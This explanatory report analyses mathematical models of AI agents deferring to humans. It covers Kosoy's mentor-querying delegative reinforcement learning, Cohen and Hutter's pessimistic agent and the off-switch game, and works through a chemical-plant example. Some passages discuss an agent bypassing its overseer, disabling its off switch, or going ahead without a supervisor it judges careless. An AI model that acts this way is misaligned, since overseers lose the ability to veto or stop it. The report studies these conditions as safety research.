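# How much human competence mentor-querying agents and the off-switch game assume

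## Two ways for an agent to leave a decision to a human

An artificial agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and receives feedback on the results. Some agents, such as surgical robots, self-driving cars and factory control systems, work where a single wrong action can do permanent damage. Researchers have proposed that such agents leave some decisions to a human, which this report calls *deference*, and have studied two main ways to do it. In one, the agent asks a human, the mentor, to choose the action whenever it is unsure. Each such request is a *query*. In the other, the agent picks an action itself but lets a human, the overseer, veto it. Mathematical results show when each arrangement works, and these results depend on how competent the human is.

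### Agents, rewards and beliefs

Most of this work uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, often a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards over time, usually discounted so that a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now, where γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts a little over a third as much as a reward now.

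The agent cannot be certain what an action will lead to, so it weights each possible outcome by its probability. The standard rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. For example, a gamble with equal chances of gaining 10 units of utility and losing 4 has an expected utility of 3, so an agent following the rule prefers it to a certain gain of 2.

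The probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief, and they should change as evidence comes in. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) give their agent a set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how observations and rewards follow from actions. The agent starts with a weight on every world-model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the world-model assigned to what the agent then saw, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose two world-models start at 0.5 each, and the agent sees a gauge reading to which one assigned probability 0.9 and the other 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, so the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

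### Why trial alone cannot be safe

The usual measure of learning is regret, the gap between what the agent achieves and what a benchmark policy would have. Benchmarks differ between papers, so a regret bound means little without knowing which one it uses. In Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the benchmark is the best policy for someone who already knows the environment. The thesis counts a class of problems as learnable if some algorithm guarantees that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, because the average regret per step then shrinks towards zero. For example, a total regret of 100 after 10,000 steps averages 0.01 per step.

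For a row of slot machines such guarantees exist. The gambler tries every machine, and a bad pull costs one pull. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a very small example in which this breaks down. An agent has two actions, A and B. As long as it takes A, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes B, it moves to a state where it receives 0 forever, whatever it does next. That state is a trap: a state from which the agent can never recover the long-run value it has lost. Now add a second world, the same in every way except that A and B have changed places, and suppose the agent does not know which world it is in. Its regret after m steps, against the best policy for the world it is actually in, then depends on the first action (assuming that it sticks with an action that has paid):

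| First action | Regret in world 1, where A pays | Regret in world 2, where B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | m |
| B | m | 0 |

Before its first action, the agent has no evidence favouring either world, so Bayes' rule leaves its beliefs unchanged. After that action it knows which world it is in, but in one of the two worlds this is too late. Randomising does not help, because an agent that picks A with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)m in world 1 and pm in world 2, and at least one of these is m/2 or more. More computing power does not help either, because the agent lacks information that only the dangerous act can supply. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) conclude more generally in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments.

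A weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually act as well as anyone could from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap trivially meets this standard, since nothing it could do there is any better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent certain to meet even this standard in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent can never give up on any course of action for good, because in some computable environment the very next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. It therefore keeps trying everything, including actions that could destroy it. If each of those attempts has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will, with probability 1. The agent can avoid this only if it permanently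 loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter regard as incapacity because such an agent can no longer do much else. The theorem assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, group approaches to the problem by their assumptions. Most research assumes that the agent can recover from every error, for instance because someone resets it after each attempt. That works in a laboratory, but a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Other research gives the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid danger. Kosoy observes that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do, but much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally. The remaining approach is outside help, which gives the agent the knowledge without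 anyone having to formalise it.

### A mentor who acts, an overseer who vetoes

In Kosoy's design, the agent has one extra action, delegation. When the agent delegates, the mentor (Kosoy's word is "advisor") takes an ordinary action, which affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The agent sees both the action and the result. In the two-action example, one query is enough if the mentor knows which action is rewarded, because the agent sees the mentor take that action and get the reward, and can repeat it from then on. Kosoy's guarantee requires a "sane" mentor, one who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking an optimal action.

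Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be mediocre, and they measure regret against that mentor instead of the best possible policy. An agent that matches a poor mentor therefore has no regret, however much more a better policy would have earned. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that its rate of queries falls to zero over time. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) have in mind a doctor who supervises AI doctors, or a driver who can take the wheel of a robotic vehicle. For Cohen and Hutter, the mentor need not be a person and can be any policy that its users already know to be safe and would like to improve on.

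The best-known model of the veto is the off-switch game, introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In this single-decision game, the agent, called the robot in the paper, is considering an action worth some amount U to the human. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0. The agent is trying to maximise the human's utility but does not know exactly what that is, so the human's response is evidence about U. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the agent's best alternative. It is positive under suitable assumptions about the human.

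The mentor helps Kosoy's agent, which does not know how the world works, while the overseer helps the agent in the off-switch game, which does not know what the human wants. Kosoy's agent can judge how well it is doing from its rewards, but the agent in the off-switch game has no reward signal from which to learn what the human wants.

A veto also needs a harmless fallback. The off-switch game assumes that stopping is harmless, which would not be true for an aircraft in flight. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had the human replace each blocked action with a safe one, so their overseer also did a little of a mentor's work. For four and a half hours, a human watched an agent learn an Atari game frame by frame and blocked every action that would have led to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic. A classifier trained to imitate the human's decisions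 then took over. The agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. A comparison agent that was heavily penalized for catastrophes but never blocked kept causing them. The blocked agents could not bypass the human, because their actions had to pass through the human before reaching the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead consider an agent that can disable its off switch, and ask whether it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

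### A constructed example: the chemical plant

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse its numbers. An agent runs a chemical plant and can raise the reactor pressure. It believes raising the pressure is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value of raising the pressure is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4, so an agent that acts alone raises it. With these payoffs, it would raise the pressure whenever it believed the probability of harm was below one third.

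The 0.2 describes the agent's uncertainty about a fact that is already settled. The higher pressure is either good or bad for this plant today, and a human may know which. In the overseer version, the agent shows the proposed change to a shift supervisor, who allows or vetoes it. If she vetoes it, the pressure stays where it is.

In the mentor version, the agent chooses a pressure each day, and too much pressure permanently destroys the plant. Destruction is a trap, so the loss is everything the plant would have earned afterwards, instead of the earlier figure of −20. When the agent queries, an experienced operator sets the pressure herself.

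### What the human has to be good at

The operator may have kept the reactor at the same pressure for twenty years because that is how she learned the job. She may never have damaged it and still not know at what pressure it would burst. She is competent at *acting safely*, which in a mentor can be enough to keep the agent out of traps. But she might well approve an unfamiliar sequence of valve changes that ends in an explosion. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about mentors in general. People avoid many dangerous sequences of actions simply because those sequences are complicated and strange, and could not recognise them as dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen count it as an advantage of their own mentor-based agent over the scheme of Saunders and colleagues that the mentor has to know one safe action and does not have to recognise every catastrophic one.

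Someone can be capable of *judging a proposal* without being able to do the job. The overseers in the Atari experiments needed no skill at the games, because Saunders and colleagues had deliberately chosen catastrophes that a human could see coming and avert at the last moment. Other failures are harder to catch. By the time a player loses a point in Pong, the decisive mistake may lie hundreds of frames back, and to veto it, an overseer would need to understand the game well. Cohen and colleagues concede that vetoing is the better remedy where a human can recognise risky actions as they come up, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well.

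The off-switch game also requires the human to choose in line with her own preferences. A supervisor may understand exactly what the higher pressure would do, dislike it, and still press "allow" because she is tired or has pressed it two hundred times that week. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model judging and choosing together, using a single function for the probability that the human allows an action, given what the action is really worth to her. Their example of an unfit overseer is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The toddler presumably prefers to arrive unhurt, but could not tell what was wrong with the car's driving. This is a failure of judgment, and it needs a different remedy from the tired supervisor's failure. A clearer display of the risks may help someone who misjudges proposals, but will do little for someone who has stopped reading them.

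Whenever the human falls short in one of these ways, we can ask whether the agent still defers and whether deferring still leads to a good outcome. An agent may defer when the outcome will be bad, or not defer when the outcome would have been good. Kosoy's agent assumes that its mentor is sane, and makes a query when it cannot be confident that the action it wants to take is safe. With a reckless mentor, it will keep asking, and the mentor may blow up the plant. An agent in the off-switch game works out whether waiting is worthwhile. If it believes that the supervisor presses buttons at random, her answer gives it no information, and it expects to do better by going ahead without her.

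*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the conditions for this kind of deference: the agent's uncertainty about its objective must be well calibrated, and it must regard the human's interventions as rational enough to be informative. The paper also cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent can serve an imperfect human better by deferring less, acting on her underlying preferences instead of following her literal instructions. The outcome then depends heavily on the agent's estimates. In the plant, an agent that bypasses a careless supervisor expects to gain 4. If the chance of harm is really 0.5, the expected value is −5, and the supervisor no longer has a chance to stop the step.

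## Delegative reinforcement learning and the mentor who never enters a trap

A mentor can be far less skilled than the agent that queries her and still keep it out of traps. Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proved this in 2019 and knew of no earlier regret bound for an agent that relies on human help in this way. The proof allows the mentor to waste most of her turns, but it requires her chance of making a fatal mistake to be exactly zero, and the agent's own safety check depends on this requirement.

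### The environment and the mentor

The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent knows the reward of each state, which lies between 0 and 1. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, so utility also lies between 0 and 1, and a regret of 0.01 is one hundredth of the largest conceivable utility. The agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter to it. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps.

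The agent does not know the transition probabilities. It starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, and the theorem assumes that one of them is true. Each hypothesis combines a full set of transition probabilities with a policy for the mentor in that environment, so the mentor's behaviour is evidence about the environment. If she would never open a certain valve in an environment where opening it is fatal, seeing her open it rules that environment out.

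Kosoy defines safety in the limit of a long horizon, as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Let Q(s, a, γ) be the utility still available to an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Action a is safe in s if the limit of Q(s, a, γ) is as high as the limit for any other action in s. An action that wastes 50 steps is safe, because 50 steps are 0.005% of a horizon of a million and a smaller share of any longer one. An action is unsafe if it has a 1% chance of leading to a state with no reward forever when another action would have earned full reward, because it loses 1% of expected utility however long the horizon is.

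For a number ε between 0 and 1, a mentor is ε-sane if two things hold in every state:

- every action that she has any chance of taking is safe;
- she has a chance greater than ε of taking some particular action that is optimal for all sufficiently long horizons.

With ε = 0.01, the mentor may spend almost 99% of her turns on harmless but useless actions. But the definition of a sane mentor covers every state, including those she would never have reached on her own, and people may not meet it in a world that a more capable agent has changed.

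The plant operator who has kept the reactor at one pressure for twenty years satisfies the safety condition. But unless that pressure is the best one, she has no chance of taking the optimal action, so she is not sane in Kosoy's sense. Kosoy has suggested a weaker sanity condition for mentors like her. The mentor would need only a small chance of taking some "good enough" action, and the agent would be compared to a lower benchmark, the best policy that uses only good-enough actions.

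### How the agent decides when to ask

The algorithm extends posterior sampling, a known method in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. Kosoy adds a safety check and a rule for discarding hypotheses:

1. At the start of every interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and works out the best policy for it.
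2. At each step, it looks up the action that this policy prescribes. If every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor a positive chance of taking that action in the current state, the agent takes it. Otherwise it queries.
3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a query, the mentor's action.
4. It sets to zero any weight that has fallen below a threshold η, and rescales the others.

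If the agent discards its sampled hypothesis before the interval ends, then for each remaining step it takes any action that passes the check, and it queries the mentor if no action passes.

The check works because a sane mentor takes only safe actions. If she has a positive probability of taking an action under the true hypothesis, that action is safe. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it checks that the probability is positive under all of them. It does not need to have seen the mentor take the action in that state.

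In the two-action example, where one action gives reward forever and the other is a trap, a sane mentor always takes A in world 1 and B in world 2. Suppose the agent draws the world 1 hypothesis, under which the best policy is to take A. Under the world 2 hypothesis, the mentor would never take A, so the agent queries her, and her action shows which world it is in.

The agent discards hypotheses whose weight falls below the threshold η, so that very improbable ones can't force queries. Without the threshold, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion could block an action that every other hypothesis allows. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), and after that nothing guarantees that its actions are safe.

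### Why the agent can outdo its mentor

Suppose the operator runs the plant at low pressure on 95% of days, earning 0.2 a day, and at medium pressure on the other 5%, earning 0.9. Her average is 0.235. The agent is at first unsure whether medium pressure would burst the reactor. It queries the operator until she happens to choose medium pressure, which takes about 20 queries on average. Her choice rules out every hypothesis in which medium pressure is fatal. The agent can then work out for itself that medium pressure is the best of the safe options and use it every day, earning 0.9 a day.

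An agent that always queried would stay safe, but it would never earn more than the mentor. Kosoy illustrates this with a row of slot machines. No machine is a trap, so a mentor who picks machines at random is sane as long as ε is smaller than one divided by the number of machines. If one machine in ten pays 1 and the others pay nothing, an agent that always delegates to this mentor earns 0.1 per step on average, and its regret stays at 0.9 per step however long the horizon is.

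### The bounds and their constants

Kosoy bounds the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, by a constant times

ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) × (1/ε + |A|),

where |A| is the number of actions and t̄ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be. The benchmark is the optimal policy for the true environment. The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and t̄/T covers the cost of starting each interval in a worse state than an optimal agent would have reached. The square root comes from time spent following wrong hypotheses, and the remaining term comes from queries. A larger η means fewer queries but a greater risk of discarding the truth. If η shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of queries then grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4).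 With a horizon of 10⁸ steps, and leaving out the constants, the regret is about 1% and the agent makes about 100 queries.

The agent makes so few queries because each one is informative. It queries about its intended action only if hypotheses with a combined weight of at least η give the mentor no chance of taking that action. The hypothesis the agent drew also has a weight of at least η, but gives her a chance of more than ε. Seeing whether she takes the action therefore helps the agent tell these hypotheses apart, and Kosoy shows that the expected information gain is at least of order ηε. The agent starts with ln N units of uncertainty, so it makes at most about ln N/(ηε) queries on average.

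The constants can be large. The bound on regret in any single environment contains a factor of N^1.5, which is about 32 for ten hypotheses and 1,000 for a hundred. With a hundred hypotheses and a horizon of 10⁸ steps, the bound would be around 10 (ignoring its other constants), which is uninformative because regret can never exceed 1. The horizon would have to be longer than 10¹² steps for the bound to fall below 1. The designer also has to fix γ in advance, because η and T depend on it.

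Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in a finite environment could eventually query the mentor in every state, whereas in the real world it never meets exactly the same state twice. They also note that the Bayesian update is intractable without strong assumptions, such as Kosoy's finite list of hypotheses. They say Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states, but Kosoy formulates the 2019 theorem in terms of the number of hypotheses and leaves a bound in terms of states to future work.

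### A mentor with a small chance of every action

People have some chance of making fatal mistakes. A common model of human choice is the noisily rational person, who chooses the better option more often when more is at stake but has at least a tiny chance of taking any action. The agent's safety check looks for a surviving hypothesis that gives the mentor zero chance of taking the intended action. If the agent's hypotheses all describe the mentor as noisily rational, the check never finds one, so every action passes as safe and the agent never queries. This is an inference from the pseudocode in Kosoy's paper, whose theorem excludes such mentors.

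Suppose in the two-action example the mentor takes the fatal action with probability 10⁻⁹ in either world. The agent draws one of the two worlds at random and takes the action that is best there. It therefore enters the trap on its first step with probability 1/2, 500 million times the mentor's risk. The agent could almost certainly have learned which world it was in from a single query, but the algorithm never makes one. Kosoy has agreed that the 2019 result sets no limit on the agent's risk when the mentor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of entering the trap.

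A designer could avoid this by writing hypotheses in which the mentor never takes an unsafe action, although the real mentor occasionally does. The agent would then query as intended. But a mistake by the mentor during a query may be fatal, and if it is not, it can mislead the agent. For example, opening a certain valve might cause an explosion one time in ten, and the mentor might open it by mistake without causing one. The agent would then drop every hypothesis in which the valve is dangerous, because those hypotheses gave the mentor no chance of opening it. If a hypothesis remains in which opening the valve is safe and useful, the agent may keep opening it until the plant explodes. This also follows from the update rule, though Kosoy does not discuss it.

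### What slips cost

Suppose now that slips do not mislead the agent and that its own actions are safe, so the only danger is a fatal slip by the mentor during a query. The risk is then roughly the number of queries times the fatal slip rate. Over a horizon of 10⁸ steps, the agent makes 100 queries, so a fatal slip rate of 10⁻⁴ per query adds a risk of about 1%, comparable to the regret the agent has anyway. The following table repeats the calculation for other horizons, again without constants.

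| Horizon in steps | Queries | Regret without slips | Risk of a fatal slip at 10⁻⁴ per query | Slip rate at which risk matches regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 10⁻² |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹⁶ | 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% | 10⁻⁸ |

At a fixed slip rate, a longer horizon makes the agent more efficient but also more likely to be destroyed. For the risk to fall as fast as the regret, the slip rate has to fall in proportion to the inverse square root of the horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs a mentor who slips one hundredth as often.

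These figures are probably optimistic. With ten hypotheses and ε = 0.1, the estimate ln N/(ηε) gives about 2,300 queries at a horizon of 10⁸ steps, and the risk rises from 1% to about 21%. The agent also queries where its hypotheses disagree about what is safe, and a human may well find those situations harder than average. Even so, the agent is much safer than the mentor would be doing the whole job herself. At one fatal slip per 10,000 actions, she would last on average about 10,000 of the 10⁸ steps.

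### The earlier version with a noisy mentor

Before the 2019 paper, Kosoy had studied a mentor who can make any mistake. In the essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the agent cannot see the rewards and has to infer them from the mentor's choices. The mentor has a rationality level ρ (the essay writes β). If an action would lose a fraction L of the achievable utility, she takes it at most e^(−ρL) times as often as her most likely action. Her most likely action is therefore always optimal.

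The agent in this version queries the mentor whenever every action's expected loss, under its current beliefs, is above a threshold of about 1/(ρt^(1/3)), where t is the horizon. It does not check for zero probabilities. In the two-action example, both actions have an expected loss of one half, so the agent queries the mentor even if the mentor has a small chance of entering the trap.

Kosoy proved that this agent's regret tends to zero as the horizon t grows, provided that ρ grows faster than t^(2/3). An example from the discussion of the essay shows how demanding this condition is. One action is a trap, another earns 0 for the current step, and a third earns 1. With a horizon of 1,000 steps, t^(2/3) is 100. If ρ is also 100, the mentor's chance of entering the trap is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, per step. Yet she may choose the action that earns 0 up to 47.5% of the time, because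 one lost reward is only a thousandth of the total. Since the same ρ applies to both kinds of mistake, making it large enough for the agent to learn from her small preferences requires a rate of fatal mistakes lower than any human could achieve. A mentor who enters the trap once in 10,000 choices has a ρ of about 9, which exceeds t^(2/3) only for horizons of up to about 28 steps.

Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a noisy mentor has some positive chance of entering a trap, so an agent that relies on her does too, and its regret must grow in proportion to time. Kosoy replied that the theorem lets both the agent's policy and the mentor's depend on the horizon. As the horizon grows, the mentor becomes more careful and the probability of entering a trap tends to zero. The reply is correct for the mentor in the theorem, but Everitt's objection still applies to a human who makes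 mistakes at the same rate however much is at stake.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced the sane mentor as a weaker requirement. Once the agent can see its rewards, the mentor no longer has to prefer the optimal action, only to take it sometimes. The proved regret over n steps is somewhat worse, of order n^(3/4) instead of n^(2/3). The 2019 version needs far fewer queries, about 100 over a horizon of 10⁸ steps, compared with about 215,000 for the agent that has to infer the rewards. But a sane mentor must have zero chance of taking a fatal action, whereas the earlier requirement allowed a very small chance.

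### Allowing a small chance of loss

Kosoy conceded in the same essay that sanity was "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", even in a version that also covers tampering with the mentor's advice. Sanity assumes a mentor who can already avoid every catastrophe, but Kosoy wanted agents that could prevent catastrophes people cannot prevent themselves. If a disaster could strike on any day until someone averts it, every day of delay loses some long-run value, so a sane mentor would have to take the best possible course at once.

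Kosoy's next step, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, followed in November 2017. It divides the states that nobody has tampered with into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is looming, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. In a dangerous state, the environment may turn catastrophic with probability δ at each step, and the mentor may make a fatal choice with probability δ. Apart from these leaks she must still be sane, with a chance above ε of taking the right step towards safety. Let τ be the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to reach a safe state. If τ is much shorter than the horizon and δ is much larger than 1 − γ, the agent's regret is at most of order

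δ × τ^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(−3/4).

This result is proved, but it tolerates only a very small leak. At a horizon of 10⁸ steps, (1 − γ)^(−3/4) is 10⁶, so δ has to be well below 10⁻⁶ per step. The slip calculation above gave a looser limit of 10⁻⁴ because it counted only the risk during queries. In a dangerous state the environment can fail at every step, and the proof does not rule out the agent staying in danger for around a million steps.

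The essay includes an example in which the mentor almost certainly fails on her own and the agent succeeds. To reach safety, someone has to carry out a plan of n binary choices. The mentor recognises the right plan when it is complete, and then carries it out with probability ε. But she searches for it by adding and deleting choices at random, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps. With n = 30, she needs about a billion steps, each with a probability of catastrophe of δ = n⁻⁵, or about 1 in 24 million. The agent has a short list of candidate plans. It can write one out and then query the mentor, who either carries it out or starts taking it apart. The mentor acts as an overseer, judging a plan that she could not have found. The essay compares this arrangement to Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, which acts as its human would approve. However, the agent's risk of catastrophe falls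 only in proportion to n^(−1/4), so n would have to reach about 10,000 to bring the risk down to 10%, ignoring constants.

In safe states, the theorem still requires the mentor to have zero probability of taking a fatal action, so it does not cover a person who makes rare fatal mistakes in ordinary conditions. Kosoy has said that it would be straightforward to extend the 2019 result to a mentor who takes unsafe actions with some probability far below ε, but had not worked out the details. Presumably the agent would then compare the mentor's probability of taking an action with a small positive threshold instead of zero. That could work only if the mentor's fatal mistakes were much rarer than her best actions and the agent knew roughly how common each was.

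MIRI's *New paper* (2019), which announces Kosoy's paper, acknowledges that the models "still make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions". It lists catastrophe mitigation among the results Kosoy left out of the paper.

### Staying close to the mentor's policy

Kosoy has also proposed limiting how far the agent's policy may depart from the mentor's. The idea comes from quantilizers, which pick at random from the best few options a trusted policy might choose, instead of always taking the best. If a quantilizer draws from the top tenth of these options, no option is more than ten times as likely as under the trusted policy, so a disaster is at most ten times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method from single choices to whole policies in a Markov decision process.

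Kosoy would limit how far the mentor-querying agent's policy can differ from the mentor's, using Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions. If the mentor loses long-run value very slowly, an agent whose policy stays close enough to hers will also lose it slowly. Kosoy expects that the agent could learn the best policy within the limit, but has presented this as a research direction, not a theorem.

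The limit would directly address the case of a mentor who has a tiny chance of taking every action, because an action she almost never takes would remain very unlikely for the agent. It would also restrict how much the agent could improve on the mentor. Suppose she takes the best action half the time. She then takes ten best actions in a row with probability 1/1,024, so an agent that reliably does so makes that sequence 1,024 times as likely. A simple cap of ten on this ratio would let the agent reliably take the best action only about three times in a row.

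### Sanity by the mentor's own beliefs

Even a careful mentor may be mistaken about what is dangerous. The theorems above in effect assume that she knows the true environment at least well enough to avoid its traps. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but argues that the mentor must have some such knowledge in cases like the two-action example, where nothing distinguishes the possible worlds beforehand.

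Kosoy's answer is to let the mentor be uncertain about the environment, as long as the mentor's choices are nearly rational given the mentor's own beliefs. For the version with hidden rewards, Kosoy proved that the agent then does almost as well as possible on average over the environments the mentor considers possible, weighted by the probabilities the mentor gives them. The proof assumes that the agent regards the mentor as well calibrated, so that if it knew the mentor gave some danger a probability of 1%, it would do the same. Kosoy's approach remains a proposal for the 2019 version, because the agent in that version always observes the full state of the environment, and the proof would need a model in which some of the state is hidden.

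Building such an agent would be the best strategy available from the mentor's point of view, but the guarantee is only as reliable as her beliefs. If the operator believes the reactor can withstand a higher pressure, the agent may learn to run it at that pressure, and the reactor could then burst without contradicting the theorem.

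## Pessimistic agents that avoid what has never happened before

Kosoy's sane mentor must avoid every trap in every state and must sometimes act optimally. Cohen and Hutter drop both conditions. Their 2020 agent is cautious because it assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar, and the mentor mainly shows it a workable way to behave. Their theorems hold for almost any mentor, even a terrible one. But the safety theorem makes an exception for whatever the mentor does herself, so safety still depends on her competence.

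The setting is also broader than Kosoy's. The environment can have infinitely many states, and what happens next can depend on the entire history, so an action that was safe when the mentor took it may not be safe now. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models, which must include the true one, and a list of policies the mentor might be following, which must include her actual policy.

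### Planning for the worst plausible world

At each step, the agent selects world-models in descending order of current weight until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected discounted reward under any of the selected world-models. The agent's own plan is the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Suppose four world-models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03. An agent with β = 0.95 selects the first three, and the fourth has no effect on its plan, even if it predicts very low reward.

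In the chemical plant, with its 0.8 chance of +10 and 0.2 chance of −20, an agent that maximises expected value raises the pressure. So does a pessimistic agent with β below 0.8, because it keeps only the favourable world-model. With β at 0.8 or above, it keeps both, sees a worst case of −20 and leaves the pressure alone. (Cohen and Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, but rescaling the payoffs would not change the comparison.)

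Such an agent would learn little by itself because it avoids whatever it is unsure about, so the mentor does the exploring. To decide whether to query her, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, according to their current weights, and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that world. It queries if this value exceeds the pessimistic value of its own plan by more than a positive random number. Suppose the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the mentor's sampled value is 0.9, and the pessimistic value of the agent's plan is 0.5. The gap is 0.4, so the agent queries with probability 0.4/2, or 20%.

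The agent also queries whenever the worst case is zero for every policy. A new agent with a high β will probably do this for some time, because it still gives weight to world-models in which any action would end its reward. It stops considering those world-models as the mentor acts and rewards keep arriving. To ensure that this phase ends, the designers must never let the real reward fall below some small positive number. In a post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen notes that breaking this rule would invalidate only the performance results, not the safety results.

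### Matching the mentor in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, as time goes on, the value of the agent's policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's and the probability of a query falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1.

As long as the mentor might do noticeably better than the agent, the agent has some chance of querying her at each step. It therefore sometimes queries her many times in a row and sees the results of her policy. World-models that predict these results wrongly lose weight, until all the models the agent keeps predict them almost correctly. Even the worst-case estimate of the reward from copying her is then close to what she would actually get. Because the agent picks the policy with the best worst case, it does at least about as well as she would and has little to gain from querying her.

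The benchmark is what the mentor could earn *from the agent's current position*. If the plant has already exploded, the mentor could earn nothing from there, so an agent that earns nothing still meets the benchmark. Only the safety theorem can therefore provide protection from traps. The results also give no convergence rate, and a query probability that falls to zero does not limit the total number of queries. If the probability fell like 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent would query about 14 times on average in the first million steps and would never stop querying, so a mentor with a fixed chance of a fatal slip per query would eventually make one.

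### The precedent theorem

An event, in Cohen and Hutter's sense, is a set of histories that end in an action. One example is every history in which the latest action opens a certain valve. Cohen gives the example "everyone is probably about to be dead". The designers do not have to define the event, as long as some program could check whether it has just happened, within a limit on time and memory, and the agent's list contains every world-model computable within a related limit.

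For any such event E, the theorem puts a lower bound on the probability that the agent, over its whole lifetime, never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. The bound is

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)).

Here μ is the true world-model, w(μ) is its initial weight, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event E. If E happens, the mentor probably took the action that caused it.

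The proof uses a copy of the true world-model with one change: once E happens, the reward is zero forever. The constant c_E is the copy's initial weight divided by that of the true model, so c_E w(μ) is simply the copy's initial weight. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Until E happens, the copy and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays at c_E.
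2. The world-models that the agent leaves out have a combined weight below 1 − β. While the copy weighs more than that, the agent must be keeping it.
3. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a worst case of zero.
4. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent queries the mentor.

The argument can fail only if misleading observations lower the weights of the true model and its copy together. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/k of its initial value is at most 1/k. Suppose the copy's initial weight, c_E w(μ), is 10⁻⁶. If 1 − β is 10⁻⁸, the argument fails only if the copy's weight falls to a hundredth of its initial value, which has a probability of at most 1%. So 99% assurance requires a β of at least 0.99999999. If 1 − β is 10⁻⁶, the lower bound on the probability that the argument holds is zero.

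The required β rises quickly with the complexity of the event. Researchers in this field commonly halve a world-model's initial weight for every extra bit in the program that computes it. An event that takes 20 extra bits to describe then has a c_E of about 10⁻⁶, and one that takes 100 bits about 10⁻³⁰. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true model starts with a large weight. This helps but leaves c_E unchanged, because the copy's weight rises in the same proportion. For the 100-bit event, 1 − β would still have to be at most about 10⁻³².

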